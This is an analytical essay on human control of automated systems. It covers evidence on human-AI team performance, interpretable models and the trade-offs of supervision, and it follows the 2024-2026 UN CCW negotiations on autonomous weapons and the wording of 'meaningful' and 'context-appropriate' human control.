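Designers can reduce the problem by having her review fewer decisions. Suppose the system marks the 100 decisions to which it assigns the lowest confidence, and these include 40 of the 50 errors. If she reviews only these and performs as before, she corrects 12 errors and adds two or three, leaving about 40. She could now wrongly override up to 20 per cent of the right decisions she sees before doing more harm than good. This works only if the system's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong, and she doesn't review the errors it makes with high confidence.

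### What experiments on people and AI have found

The numbers in the illustration are invented, but experiments have found a similar effect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

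The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows this contrast clearly because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks and people used the same interface.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
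|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People added about 40 errors to the AI's 270 in every thousand reviews, but removed about 170 in every thousand bird images. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a supervisor helps least when the AI is much better than she is at the task, which is also when organisations are most tempted to let it act alone.

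Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Still, the agreement between the two analyses makes it less likely that the pattern was peculiar to older systems.

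These findings apply fairly directly to a person who approves recommendations, since in over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. They are weaker evidence about a supervisor who only watches and occasionally intervenes. The experiments also measured outcomes such as accuracy, speed and quality, so a supervisor who prevented a few disasters but made many small mistakes could score badly.

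The experiments suggest that designers could also avoid the conflict by dividing the work between the person and the AI instead of giving the person a veto over all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the earlier analysis had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. The division of work may also not be what caused the better results, because tasks that are easy to divide may differ from others in other ways.

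### When there is no time to approve

A person who approves each action slows the system down. Suppose a ship has twenty seconds to shoot down six missiles, and an officer needs five seconds to examine each one and approve a shot. She can approve only four shots, so two missiles get through.

More staff would help only up to a point. Boulanin and colleagues report that Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed a formula for staffing remotely operated vehicles, with one person for each vehicle, one for each payload (the equipment a vehicle carries) and one safety officer. Ten drones with one camera each would need 21 people. With fewer people, errors may go unnoticed, but with too many, coordination becomes inefficient. A second officer on the ship could take half the missiles, but each officer would still need time to look at the screen before approving a shot.

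Often, however, a machine can take a quick, harmless step while a person thinks. A bank's software can freeze a suspicious payment within milliseconds, and an employee can decide an hour later whether to release it. This works because a freeze is easy to undo. The officer on the ship can't undo either a shot or a missile strike. So speed rules out human approval only when acting and waiting both have irreversible results and a person has too little time to choose between them.

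This condition is narrower than it may seem. Boulanin and colleagues found that existing weapons typically apply force on their own only to predefined objects, when events move too fast for people to respond. Robotic sentry guns can detect and track a target by themselves, but a person in a command centre decides whether to fire. That person usually has time to decide when someone is walking towards a fence, so an army that wanted its sentry guns to fire without approval would need a reason other than the speed required to stop missiles.

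Individual approval may also matter least in missile defence. Boulanin and colleagues think a strict requirement that a person reason about every use of force would generally rule out autonomous weapons, perhaps with an exception for unoccupied military targets such as missiles. People in aircraft would still be in danger, but a missile-defence crew can partly protect them beforehand by warning civilian pilots away by radio.

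### Are understandable models less accurate?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls the common belief that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict a "myth". By interpretable models, she means ones that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules, not opaque models with an explanation added afterwards. She complains that a graph from the Pentagon's research agency, which shows more explainable methods as less accurate, is not based on any data.

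Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. She says a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. The simpler model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistyped 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

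Understanding a model can also help people improve it. Rudin worked to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods she compared differed by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained much more by examining what the models did, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. A test that compares finished models on fixed data would not measure this improvement.

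Her claim is about what is necessary, so a few cases in which the opaque model is more accurate do not refute it, though they affect how much accuracy an organisation might have to give up. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin, and a study of public policy that found no direct trade-off. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones.

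Whether the remaining tenth matters depends on the task. Suppose always guessing the most common answer is right 60 per cent of the time and a complex model is right 90 per cent of the time. A simple model that achieves nine-tenths of that improvement is right 87 per cent of the time, so it makes 13 errors in every hundred decisions instead of 10. Three extra errors matter little in film recommendations but a great deal in cancer screening.

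Newer methods may narrow the difference. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network for tabular data that matched opaque models on several datasets and fell slightly behind on others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for tasks that sort cases into two classes, so nobody can simply choose the best method in advance. Methods that search for especially simple models also took much longer to train. The study compared interpretable methods only with one another, so it doesn't settle Rudin's dispute, but it suggests that an organisation should try several interpretable methods before concluding that it needs an opaque model.

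*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2024), a Danish study, measured this trade-off by testing how well different models predict which students will finish their degrees. Each model's score was how often it would rank a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen dropout.

| Way of ranking students | Pairs ranked correctly |
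|---|---|
| Average school grade and choice of programme | At most 64.6% |
| Logistic regression, which adds up weighted grades | 68.5% |
| Transformer, an opaque neural network | 69.6% |

Denmark had decided to cut university admissions by 10 per cent. Nielsen and colleagues estimated that using the logistic regression to choose whom to turn away would raise government revenue by $86 million a year, compared with the existing rankings. The transformer would produce 136 more graduates than the logistic regression, worth another $31 million. Choosing the model that people can understand would therefore give up some revenue but keep almost three-quarters of the transformer's gain. The government would also find its decisions easier to explain to rejected applicants.

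Rudin's case is strongest for data in which each number already means something, such as a grade or an age. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. A pixel means nothing by itself, and nobody has a three-rule model that can recognise a child in the road. The conflict between interpretability and accuracy is therefore more serious for cars, drones and weapons than for courts and universities.

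### What limits on scope and learning give up

Limits that make a system easier to predict also prevent it from doing useful work outside those limits. Wood's anti-tank weapon endangers fewer farmers if its user launches it only at night, but then it can't be used against tanks that attack during the day.

Banning a system from learning during use also reduces its accuracy, because the world changes while the system stays the same. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which tried to predict outbreaks from people's searches. It did well at first, but its programmers had not anticipated how much search algorithms and people's behaviour would change, and Google withdrew it.

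The accuracy lost by testing each version before use depends largely on how often people update the system. Suppose a bank's software catches 90 per cent of frauds when it is new, and the rate falls by three percentage points a month as criminals find new methods. If the bank retrains and tests the software every six months, the average rate is about 81 per cent. If it does so every month, the average is about 88.5 per cent. A version that learned continuously might stay at 90 per cent, but nobody would have tested the version in use on any given day. By updating monthly instead, the bank gives up about 1.5 points but can test every version first.

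Designers can remove most of the conflict between adaptability and predictability when circumstances change more slowly than people can test an update, but not when an enemy changes his jamming signal every few minutes. The user then has to choose between a fixed system that may soon stop working and a learning system whose behavior she can't predict. She might let the learning system learn only harmless things, such as which radio frequency to use, while the definition of a target stays fixed.

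People can also limit what information a system uses. Nielsen and colleagues' main models used only grades and enrolment details. When the researchers added students' backgrounds, applications and human assessments, the best score rose only to 70.5 per cent. Denmark deliberately ignores the order in which applicants list their choices when ranking applicants, so they gain nothing by misstating their preferences. This slightly lowers measured accuracy but protects the system from manipulation, which might have reduced accuracy more later.

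### Can a system have both?

Shneiderman thinks designers create some of these conflicts by assuming that more automation must mean less human control. He blames a well-known scale from 1978, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human, so that any increase in automation counts as a loss of control. He proposes measuring the two separately and illustrates this with different versions of a hospital device that gives painkillers.

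| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low human control** | A drip gives a fixed amount | A machine chooses doses from sensor readings, which don't measure how much pain the patient feels |
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for more, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses | The patient squeezes a trigger, the machine works out a suitable dose, and a control centre monitors hundreds of devices |

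The last version is attractive because the patient knows how much pain she is in and the machine can calculate what dose is safe. A person's control makes a system more accurate when she has information or skill that the system lacks, as in Shneiderman's best examples. This may also explain why people improved the results for bird images but not for fake reviews.

He also warns that people can have too much control. A jet engine's reverse thrusters work only when a landing-gear sensor shows that the aircraft is on the ground, so a pilot can't engage them by mistake in flight. A breath test can stop a drunk driver from starting the car. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates his framework and treats too much automation and too much human control as separate risks.

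Shneiderman accepts that some devices, such as airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons, need high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. He also admits that there are no objective measures of control, that people may lose skills they seldom use, and that they find it hard to stay vigilant. Without such measures, a manufacturer can claim that its product offers high human control just because it has many buttons. Most of the users he considers want the result and can judge it for themselves, so the framework offers less guidance when a system acts on someone else, such as the person a weapon has selected.

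### The argument from performance

Where design cannot remove a conflict, somebody has to decide whether control is worth its cost. The argument from performance holds that it often isn't:

1. In some tasks, a system acting alone does less harm than it would under human control.
2. If people insist on control in those tasks, more people will be hurt or killed.
3. Nobody should require this without a very good reason.
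4. So people should not require human control in those tasks.

In an invented example, human drivers would kill 1,000 people over a given distance, automated cars with human supervisors would kill 600, and automated cars alone would kill 400. Requiring supervisors would then result in 200 more deaths than letting the cars drive alone. Arkin's suggestion that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do could support a similar argument about weapons.

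The first premise needs to compare the system alone with the system and people working together. People often state it more weakly, as the claim that the system does less harm than people, which is not enough. If supervised cars killed only 300 people, the unsupervised cars would still be safer than human drivers, but removing the supervisors would lead to 100 more deaths. The meta-analyses suggest that either the system alone or the system with people can do better.

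The conclusion is also too broad, because the figures are evidence only against having supervisors intervene while the car is driving. Other people decide where the cars may go, investigate crashes and take faulty models off the road. If they make the cars safer, the argument supports their control.

### Rare disasters and unrealistic tests

One reply is that a good observed average can hide rare but grave errors. Suppose human operators cause 100 deaths a year. An automated system causes 50 in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared fault kills another 2,000. Its true average is 50 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 150 deaths a year, more than the human operators cause. Yet there is about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten years will pass without the disaster, in which case the system will appear to have halved deaths.

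This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a short record, but it shows that the estimate was wrong, not that people should ignore averages. If the system did less harm even with disasters included, a critic would have to argue that 2,000 deaths at once are worse than 2,000 separate ones. That view is defensible, since a disaster can destroy a whole town. But it justifies a human supervisor only if she could prevent the disaster, and people are bad at catching rare failures. Limiting how many vehicles run the same software might do more.

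Another reply is that the tests in which systems do well differ from real use. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that machines could outperform people at recognising objects, but only in narrow circumstances, such as searching a database of pictures. Machines have improved a great deal since then, but good results on stored pictures are still weak evidence of how a system will handle smoke, decoys or a man who is trying to surrender.

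In the Danish study, Nielsen and colleagues have completion data only for students whom universities admitted. These data are enough to judge which admitted students the government should have turned away. But they do not show how well the researchers' models would rank rejected applicants, so the results do not support using the models to choose among everyone who applies.

This reply is a reason to demand realistic trials before removing people, and good trials could eventually answer it. The same concern applies to the evidence against human supervisors. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks and participants in their analysis may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. A critic therefore needs to check both sets of test results before dismissing the machine's as artificial and accepting the supervisor's.

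### Responsibility and the claim to a human decision

A different objection is that someone should be responsible for a harmful decision even if this does not reduce the harm. Boulanin and colleagues add that other people must be able to contest that person's reasons.

But a supervisor may be the wrong person to hold responsible. If her interventions make a car more dangerous, her responsibility for its crashes would exceed her ability to control it, a mismatch that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to avoid. The managers who released the car can explain why they did so and had the authority not to. In the invented example, society would be sacrificing 200 lives for a kind of responsibility that it could mostly get by holding the managers to account. This objection therefore supports control over deployment more than control over each action.

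The hardest reply to answer is that the people affected may have a claim to a human decision, however accurate the machine is. In war, this is partly because a soldier may show mercy by holding fire when the law would allow him to shoot. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a weapon that fires whenever its sensors match a profile removes this discretion. A test of accuracy would not count this as a loss, and if it rewards attacking every lawful target, it would count sparing one as an error. The comparison in the first premise therefore assumes an answer to part of the moral question.

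The claim is stronger for some people than for others. A soldier whom a weapon might select may want a person to make that decision, while a family living nearby may want whichever arrangement is least likely to kill them. If human decisions put more civilians at risk, respecting the soldier's claim exposes other people to that risk.

Outside war, an organisation can sometimes let people choose to be assessed by a human. Danish universities rank all applicants by their grades, but applicants can also ask for a human assessment. Students who get in this way have lower grades on average but are more likely to finish. Predictive models were still better than the assessors at identifying which of these students would drop out. The 10% of students a model would have rejected had a completion rate at least 6.5 percentage points lower than the 10% the assessors had ranked last.

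Nielsen and colleagues estimate that people overriding a model's rankings would cost $15.6 million a year by making the selection worse. When the number of places is fixed, an official who moves one applicant up the list also moves another down, perhaps one whose case no human has considered. A university that wants to honour the claim to a human decision would therefore need a person to consider both applicants, which makes the decision slower and more expensive.

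## How the concept has been used in the talks on autonomous weapons

Accuracy tests cannot show how much harm people should accept to have a human make the decision. Governments have been trying to settle this question for weapons since 2014, through negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted this treaty in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and it has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

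Suppose a naval officer sends an uncrewed boat to guard a harbour overnight. The boat carries a gun and fires at any small craft whose size, speed and radar signature match the enemy's explosive-laden drone boats. The enemy jams radio signals, so she may be unable to contact the boat once it has left. She chose the night, the place and the target profile, and diplomats in the talks on autonomous weapons have had to find wording that settles whether those choices amount to meaningful human control.

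### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The organisation Article 36, which coined "meaningful human control" in 2013, later explained why it thought existing law needed the concept. The law of armed conflict gives duties to the people who plan an attack, but Article 36 (2016) feared that states would interpret "an attack" more and more broadly, until human legal judgement meant very little. For example, if a month of patrols along a whole coast counts as one attack, an officer's boats may fire hundreds of times after she has made only one legal judgement.

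Campaigners still use the phrase. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told the diplomats that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The diplomats moved to other wording. In 2024, their expert group began working on a draft called the rolling text, which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a version from November 2024 treated "context-appropriate" human control and judgement as essential and would have prohibited weapons that operate without it.

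The new adjective allows for different kinds of control in different contexts, such as an anti-missile gun at sea and a drone over a town, but it doesn't specify which kind each context needs. The officer could argue that very little control is appropriate in a jammed harbour, and a critic could reply that such a boat shouldn't be used there.

By December 2025, the draft no longer contained the prohibition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) stated instead that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to comply with international law, and that states "should" ensure it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair had also moved the phrase from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part specifically on autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Australia has argued that the phrase is not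 an existing norm of humanitarian law. Existing law already binds states, whereas a new norm would bind only those that accept it.

### How the December draft turned control into measures

The December draft was more specific about what states should do. It listed measures that could apply to the harbour boat as follows.

| Measure | In the harbour | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations | The officer and her superiors judge whether the boat can tell drones from fishing boats | How well they must understand the boat |
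| Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | The boat may attack only drone boats, within two kilometres, for eight hours, and at most three times | How generous the limits may be |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | The boat can't start attacking slower craft because it has learned that drones slow down near the harbour | Which changes are significant |
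| Timely deactivation "and/or" a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself | The officer sends a radio command, or a timer disarms the gun at dawn | Whether any person must be able to stop the boat |

These measures are close to the operational constraints that Wood proposes, and an off-the-loop weapon could satisfy all of them. Because of the words "and/or", a timer is enough, even if the officer realises at midnight that fishermen have entered the harbour and can't call the boat back.

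The draft also provided that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", so states and individuals always remain accountable for their decisions. This means they can't avoid responsibility by blaming the boat. But the provision doesn't resolve the doubt, raised by Matthias and Sparrow, that it would be fair to blame the officer for something she could neither foresee nor prevent.

A fifth measure confined weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) traces this restriction to the draft of May 2025 and describes it as a limit to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. Other things become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. A civilian bus may be a target while it carries soldiers, but may no longer be one when a weapon finds it. The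 harbour boat would face the same difficulty with a fishing boat that had carried ammunition the night before. The status of a drone boat full of explosives doesn't change in this way, so the officer can rely more safely on a profile she set hours earlier.

The July 2026 draft no longer contained this restriction. The ICRC wanted it restored, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. No version of the draft had contained such a ban in a form that all states accepted.

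### How predictability returned and disappeared again

Earlier drafts called for weapons that were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December 2025 draft omitted all four words and called instead for the people responsible to be able to "adequately" anticipate and control a weapon's effects.

The December wording was arguably an improvement for predictability, because it referred to the people using the weapon and the effects they have to judge. The officer doesn't need to foresee the boat's route around the harbour if she can foresee what it will sink. But good foresight can't replace traceability and explainability, which investigators need when foresight has failed. If the boat sinks a ferry, they have to find out whether someone entered the wrong profile or the software misread the radar.

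The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" appeared again in the July 2026 draft. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) required weapons to have these qualities in their operation and functioning. The ICRC thought that this paragraph and a prohibition on using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit would together put the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks into practice.

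The terms were disputed again in the group's last week, from 31 August to 4 September. In another United Nations transcript, Australia acknowledges that some delegations considered "predictable" and "explainable" important, but says it finds it hard to draft with terms that have separate technical meanings. The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record, he explains that he kept the paragraph but added clarifications because some states did not regard these as agreed legal terms with a shared meaning.

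Switzerland called the revised draft a minimum and warned that any further dilution could endanger the whole package. Brazil said further dilution would be untenable. The group still made several more changes before adopting its report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the deletions, including all four words. It blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text in general, but doesn't say which of them objected to which words.

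| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Absent, with "adequately anticipated and controlled" effects instead | Required | Absent |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure due regard for them | Part of what a human must be able to assess | Absent |

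The report is officially dated 4 September, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that allows a meeting to continue past its deadline.

When he presented the report the following week, In den Bosch said it required that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement serves part of the purpose of predictability. It is harder to see how it would help the investigators of the sunken ferry, since the only effects it covers are those somebody expected.

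There is a reasonable case for leaving out "explainable", because explanations can make people less likely to catch a machine's errors, and a treaty that required them without stating their purpose might do little good. But the chair had offered a clarification, and the group could have defined the word more narrowly, for instance as a record of the settings and sensor readings behind each shot. Removing the word avoided the argument over its definition.

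Two other deletions affect who has to exercise control, and why. The December draft applied its measures to the design and development of weapons as well as their use, but Human Rights Watch reports that the final text no longer refers to these stages. Design matters because the officer can set a timer only if a designer gave the boat one. The report still provides for legal reviews of weapons, which might catch a defect like a missing timer before anyone deploys them.

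Removing ethics from the report weakens the third purpose of control, respect for the people a decision affects, because existing humanitarian law doesn't clearly forbid a machine from selecting a person to kill. The report doesn't mention ethics or include a ban on targeting people, so it deals mainly with preventing harm and keeping someone responsible.

### Why the order of the words mattered

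Delegations spent much of an afternoon discussing a change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations' automatically produced transcript of that meeting, Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase encouraged people to read it as requiring ongoing human control over the operation of a weapon. In its view, people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision.

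The United Kingdom also supported the new order, but for a different reason. It argued that armed forces rely on many controls, some on people and some on equipment, and that human control is only one kind. It held that a human must make the legal judgement that these controls put into effect. On this view, the two-kilometre limit on the harbour boat is a control, and the officer's decision that two kilometres is safe is the human judgement.

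Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human. In a statement to the same session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch likewise asked the group to link "human" to both nouns. The worry is understandable, because "control" alone could describe a boat whose software controls its gun perfectly, even if no person controls the software. Greece accepted the new word order, reasoning that the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control.

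The ICRC wants far stricter rules than Israel does, but it agreed with Israel that humanitarian law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself. It told the group that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Singapore also made a practical argument about air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. It thought that a requirement to keep giving effect to human judgement throughout such an operation would be impossible to meet and would contradict the idea of autonomy.

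So by 2026 many of the delegations that disagreed about the wording did not disagree about whether someone had to watch every shot. The chair's understanding of which weapons the report covers is consistent with this. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, he explained that it covers a weapon that itself determines which objects to attack within a class of targets. It apparently does not cover a weapon limited to a "specific group of targets" that the people planning the attack have identified themselves. If the officer sees six drone boats on her radar and sends her boat to destroy that formation, she has chosen the group, even if the boat chooses the order. But if she sends it to attack any drone boat that turns up, the boat chooses the targets.

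This is a sensible place to draw a line because it separates an officer who knows what is there from one relying on a forecast. The distinction will be hard to apply when the six boats scatter among fishing vessels and her weapon has to find them again.

### Obligations or options?

The more serious disagreement was over whether states must take all the measures of control or may choose among them. The ICRC insisted that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, although the details will vary. It pointed out that the measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration, and are therefore already a bare minimum. Bangladesh complained that phrases in the chair's latest suggestions, such as "can limit" and "taking into account", risked making safeguards optional.

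Canada took the opposite view. It did not believe the measures were existing or cumulative obligations, and it wanted states to be able to respond to their own circumstances. Canada does not oppose human control, and it preferred the original phrase, so the disagreement is not simply between supporters and opponents of control.

The chair's suggestions also left out the limit on the number of attacks. Some delegations apparently considered it redundant because the text already mentioned the scale of an operation. The ICRC asked for the limit to be restored, and the harbour example illustrates why it matters. Two armed boats could patrol the same two kilometres for the same eight hours, one with permission to attack three times and the other thirty. If the target profile turned out to match the local fishing fleet, the second could attack up to twenty-seven more fishing boats than the first.

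Behind these arguments are broader positions on whether the world needs new rules at all.

| | What control should involve | New binding rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch | Meaningful human control, with a ban on weapons that lack it or that target people | Yes |
| ICRC | Control over effects through compulsory limits, with a ban on weapons that target people | Yes |
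| Austria | Humans always remain in control | Yes |
| Turkey | Human judgement and control under existing law, without constant direct control | No |
| Russia | Human control in forms that each state chooses | No |
| United States | Compliance with existing law, and under its own policy "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No |

The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people rests on practical risks as well as dignity. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that criminals and armed groups might acquire them, and so might police forces, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. A state could accept that these risks are real even if it believed that its own army would use the weapons carefully.

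Austria regretted many of the late deletions but still saw the report as a basis for a treaty. It wanted to avoid many different national approaches and thought another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September.

At the same meeting Russia described human control as an important element in complying with humanitarian law, but held that states should decide on its forms and methods. It saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia is right that armies differ and that humanitarian law applies to a weapon even without a special rule, so an indiscriminate attack is illegal whatever form of control the attacker has chosen. But if each state may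 choose its own form of control, other states will find it hard to show that any form is inadequate until after an attack. Article 36 had a similar concern in 2013, when Britain could promise human control without ruling out any particular weapon.

Turkey joined the consensus only on stated conditions. Before the report's adoption, it put on record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the rule on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions that a person has already authorised, including navigation and self-protection. Autonomous navigation, such as a boat steering round a buoy, is unlikely to draw objections, but self-protection could be a much larger exception if it allows the boat to fire on anyone who comes too close.

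Reuters reported in March 2026, in an article carried by ThePrint, that the United States and Russia are among the states that consider existing law sufficient. In September the United States, supported by the United Kingdom and Canada, proposed that the report refer to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict. Campaigners had wanted the broader term "international law". Human Rights Watch describes the final scope as humanitarian law only, whereas the chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may leave room for other bodies of law. Both descriptions exclude the use of autonomous weapons by police in peacetime.

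### Levels of control

Some scholars have looked for a position between requiring a person to make every decision and leaving everything to the state. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a long-standing critic of autonomous weapons, distinguishes five levels of human control.

| Level | Who does what | In the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person considers a target and starts the attack | The officer studies a craft on camera and fires |
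| 2 | Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses | She picks one of four craft that the software has marked |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | She presses "yes" for the craft it has chosen |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | She has eight seconds to stop the gun |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | The boat fires while she is out of contact |

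Sharkey prefers the first level, and accepts the second if the person has the time and information to think about each target. He is wary of the third because of automation bias. The fourth makes this bias worse, because the attack goes ahead unless the person objects.

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt these levels into what they call a differentiated model, in which the level required depends on the mission and its targets, the surroundings, and how the weapon works. States would agree on rules of the form "if a weapon has these features, then people must have at least this much control". The default would be one of the two most demanding levels. States could agree on exceptions, and the clearest candidate is defence against incoming missiles, for which supervision with a veto may be enough.

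This would supply what "context-appropriate" leaves out and address Singapore's concern about air defence without weakening the rule for other weapons. The officer's boat might qualify for an exception if its targets were always uncrewed, but not if some might have people aboard. The state that wanted less control would have to justify it, which seems right when the people at risk have no say.

But the levels rank weapons by what a person does at the moment of attack, which can be misleading. At level 5, the officer may have spent a day choosing a stretch of water where only drone boats could appear and limited her boat to three attacks. At level 3, a tired operator may approve three hundred recommendations in a shift. The level 5 arrangement could well be safer, and responsibility for it could be easier to trace. The model therefore works better alongside the limits in the December draft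 than as a replacement for them. States would also have to negotiate the exceptions one by one, and each would want an exception for the weapons it already has.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference, which takes place every five years. Support for a treaty had been growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them members of the convention. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 members. Those 70 were about 55 per cent of the membership, which the chair had put at 128.

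Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol with binding prohibitions and controls. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

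The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November without such a mandate. The Swiss diplomat who presided told reporters that participants had settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, also reports that most states supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one.

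The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. A News reports that a binding protocol remains possible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing to a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee had approved the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) quotes the director of Stop Killer Robots, who warns that the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

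Both reactions have some basis. The group's old mandate was to produce "elements" of an instrument, and its new one is to produce the instrument itself, which is progress. But the group has postponed the question that divided it most, whether the instrument will be binding, and must settle it by consensus. A state that prefers no binding rules loses little by continuing to talk while armies keep acquiring the weapons.

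### Did the vagueness help?

Roff and Moyes defended the vagueness of "meaningful" as a way of inviting people to define the control they want. The phrase partly served that purpose. Diplomats began with a slogan and spent three years discussing areas and durations of operation, target types and deactivation. Even Russia, which wants no new rules, accepts that human control matters. A precise demand in 2014 that a person approve each shot would probably have ended the talks quickly, because several states already had missile defences that could not meet it.

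Consensus also favours vague wording. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 128 members has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a specific clause, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is about 28 per cent (0.99¹²⁸). Real governments do not decide independently, because they form blocs and exchange concessions, but the calculation shows why a clause that almost all of them support can still be dropped on the last night.

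The vagueness also had a drawback, because Austria and Turkey both joined the consensus on control and human judgement while reading it differently. If the officer's boat spent eight hours out of contact among small craft, some of them crewed, Austria could cite the report to argue that she had too little control. Turkey could cite the same paragraph to argue that constant direct control is not required and that she had authorised the mission. The delegations knew about the disagreement, since Turkey had announced its reading before the adoption, but someone who hears only that governments have agreed on the need for human control is more likely to miss it.

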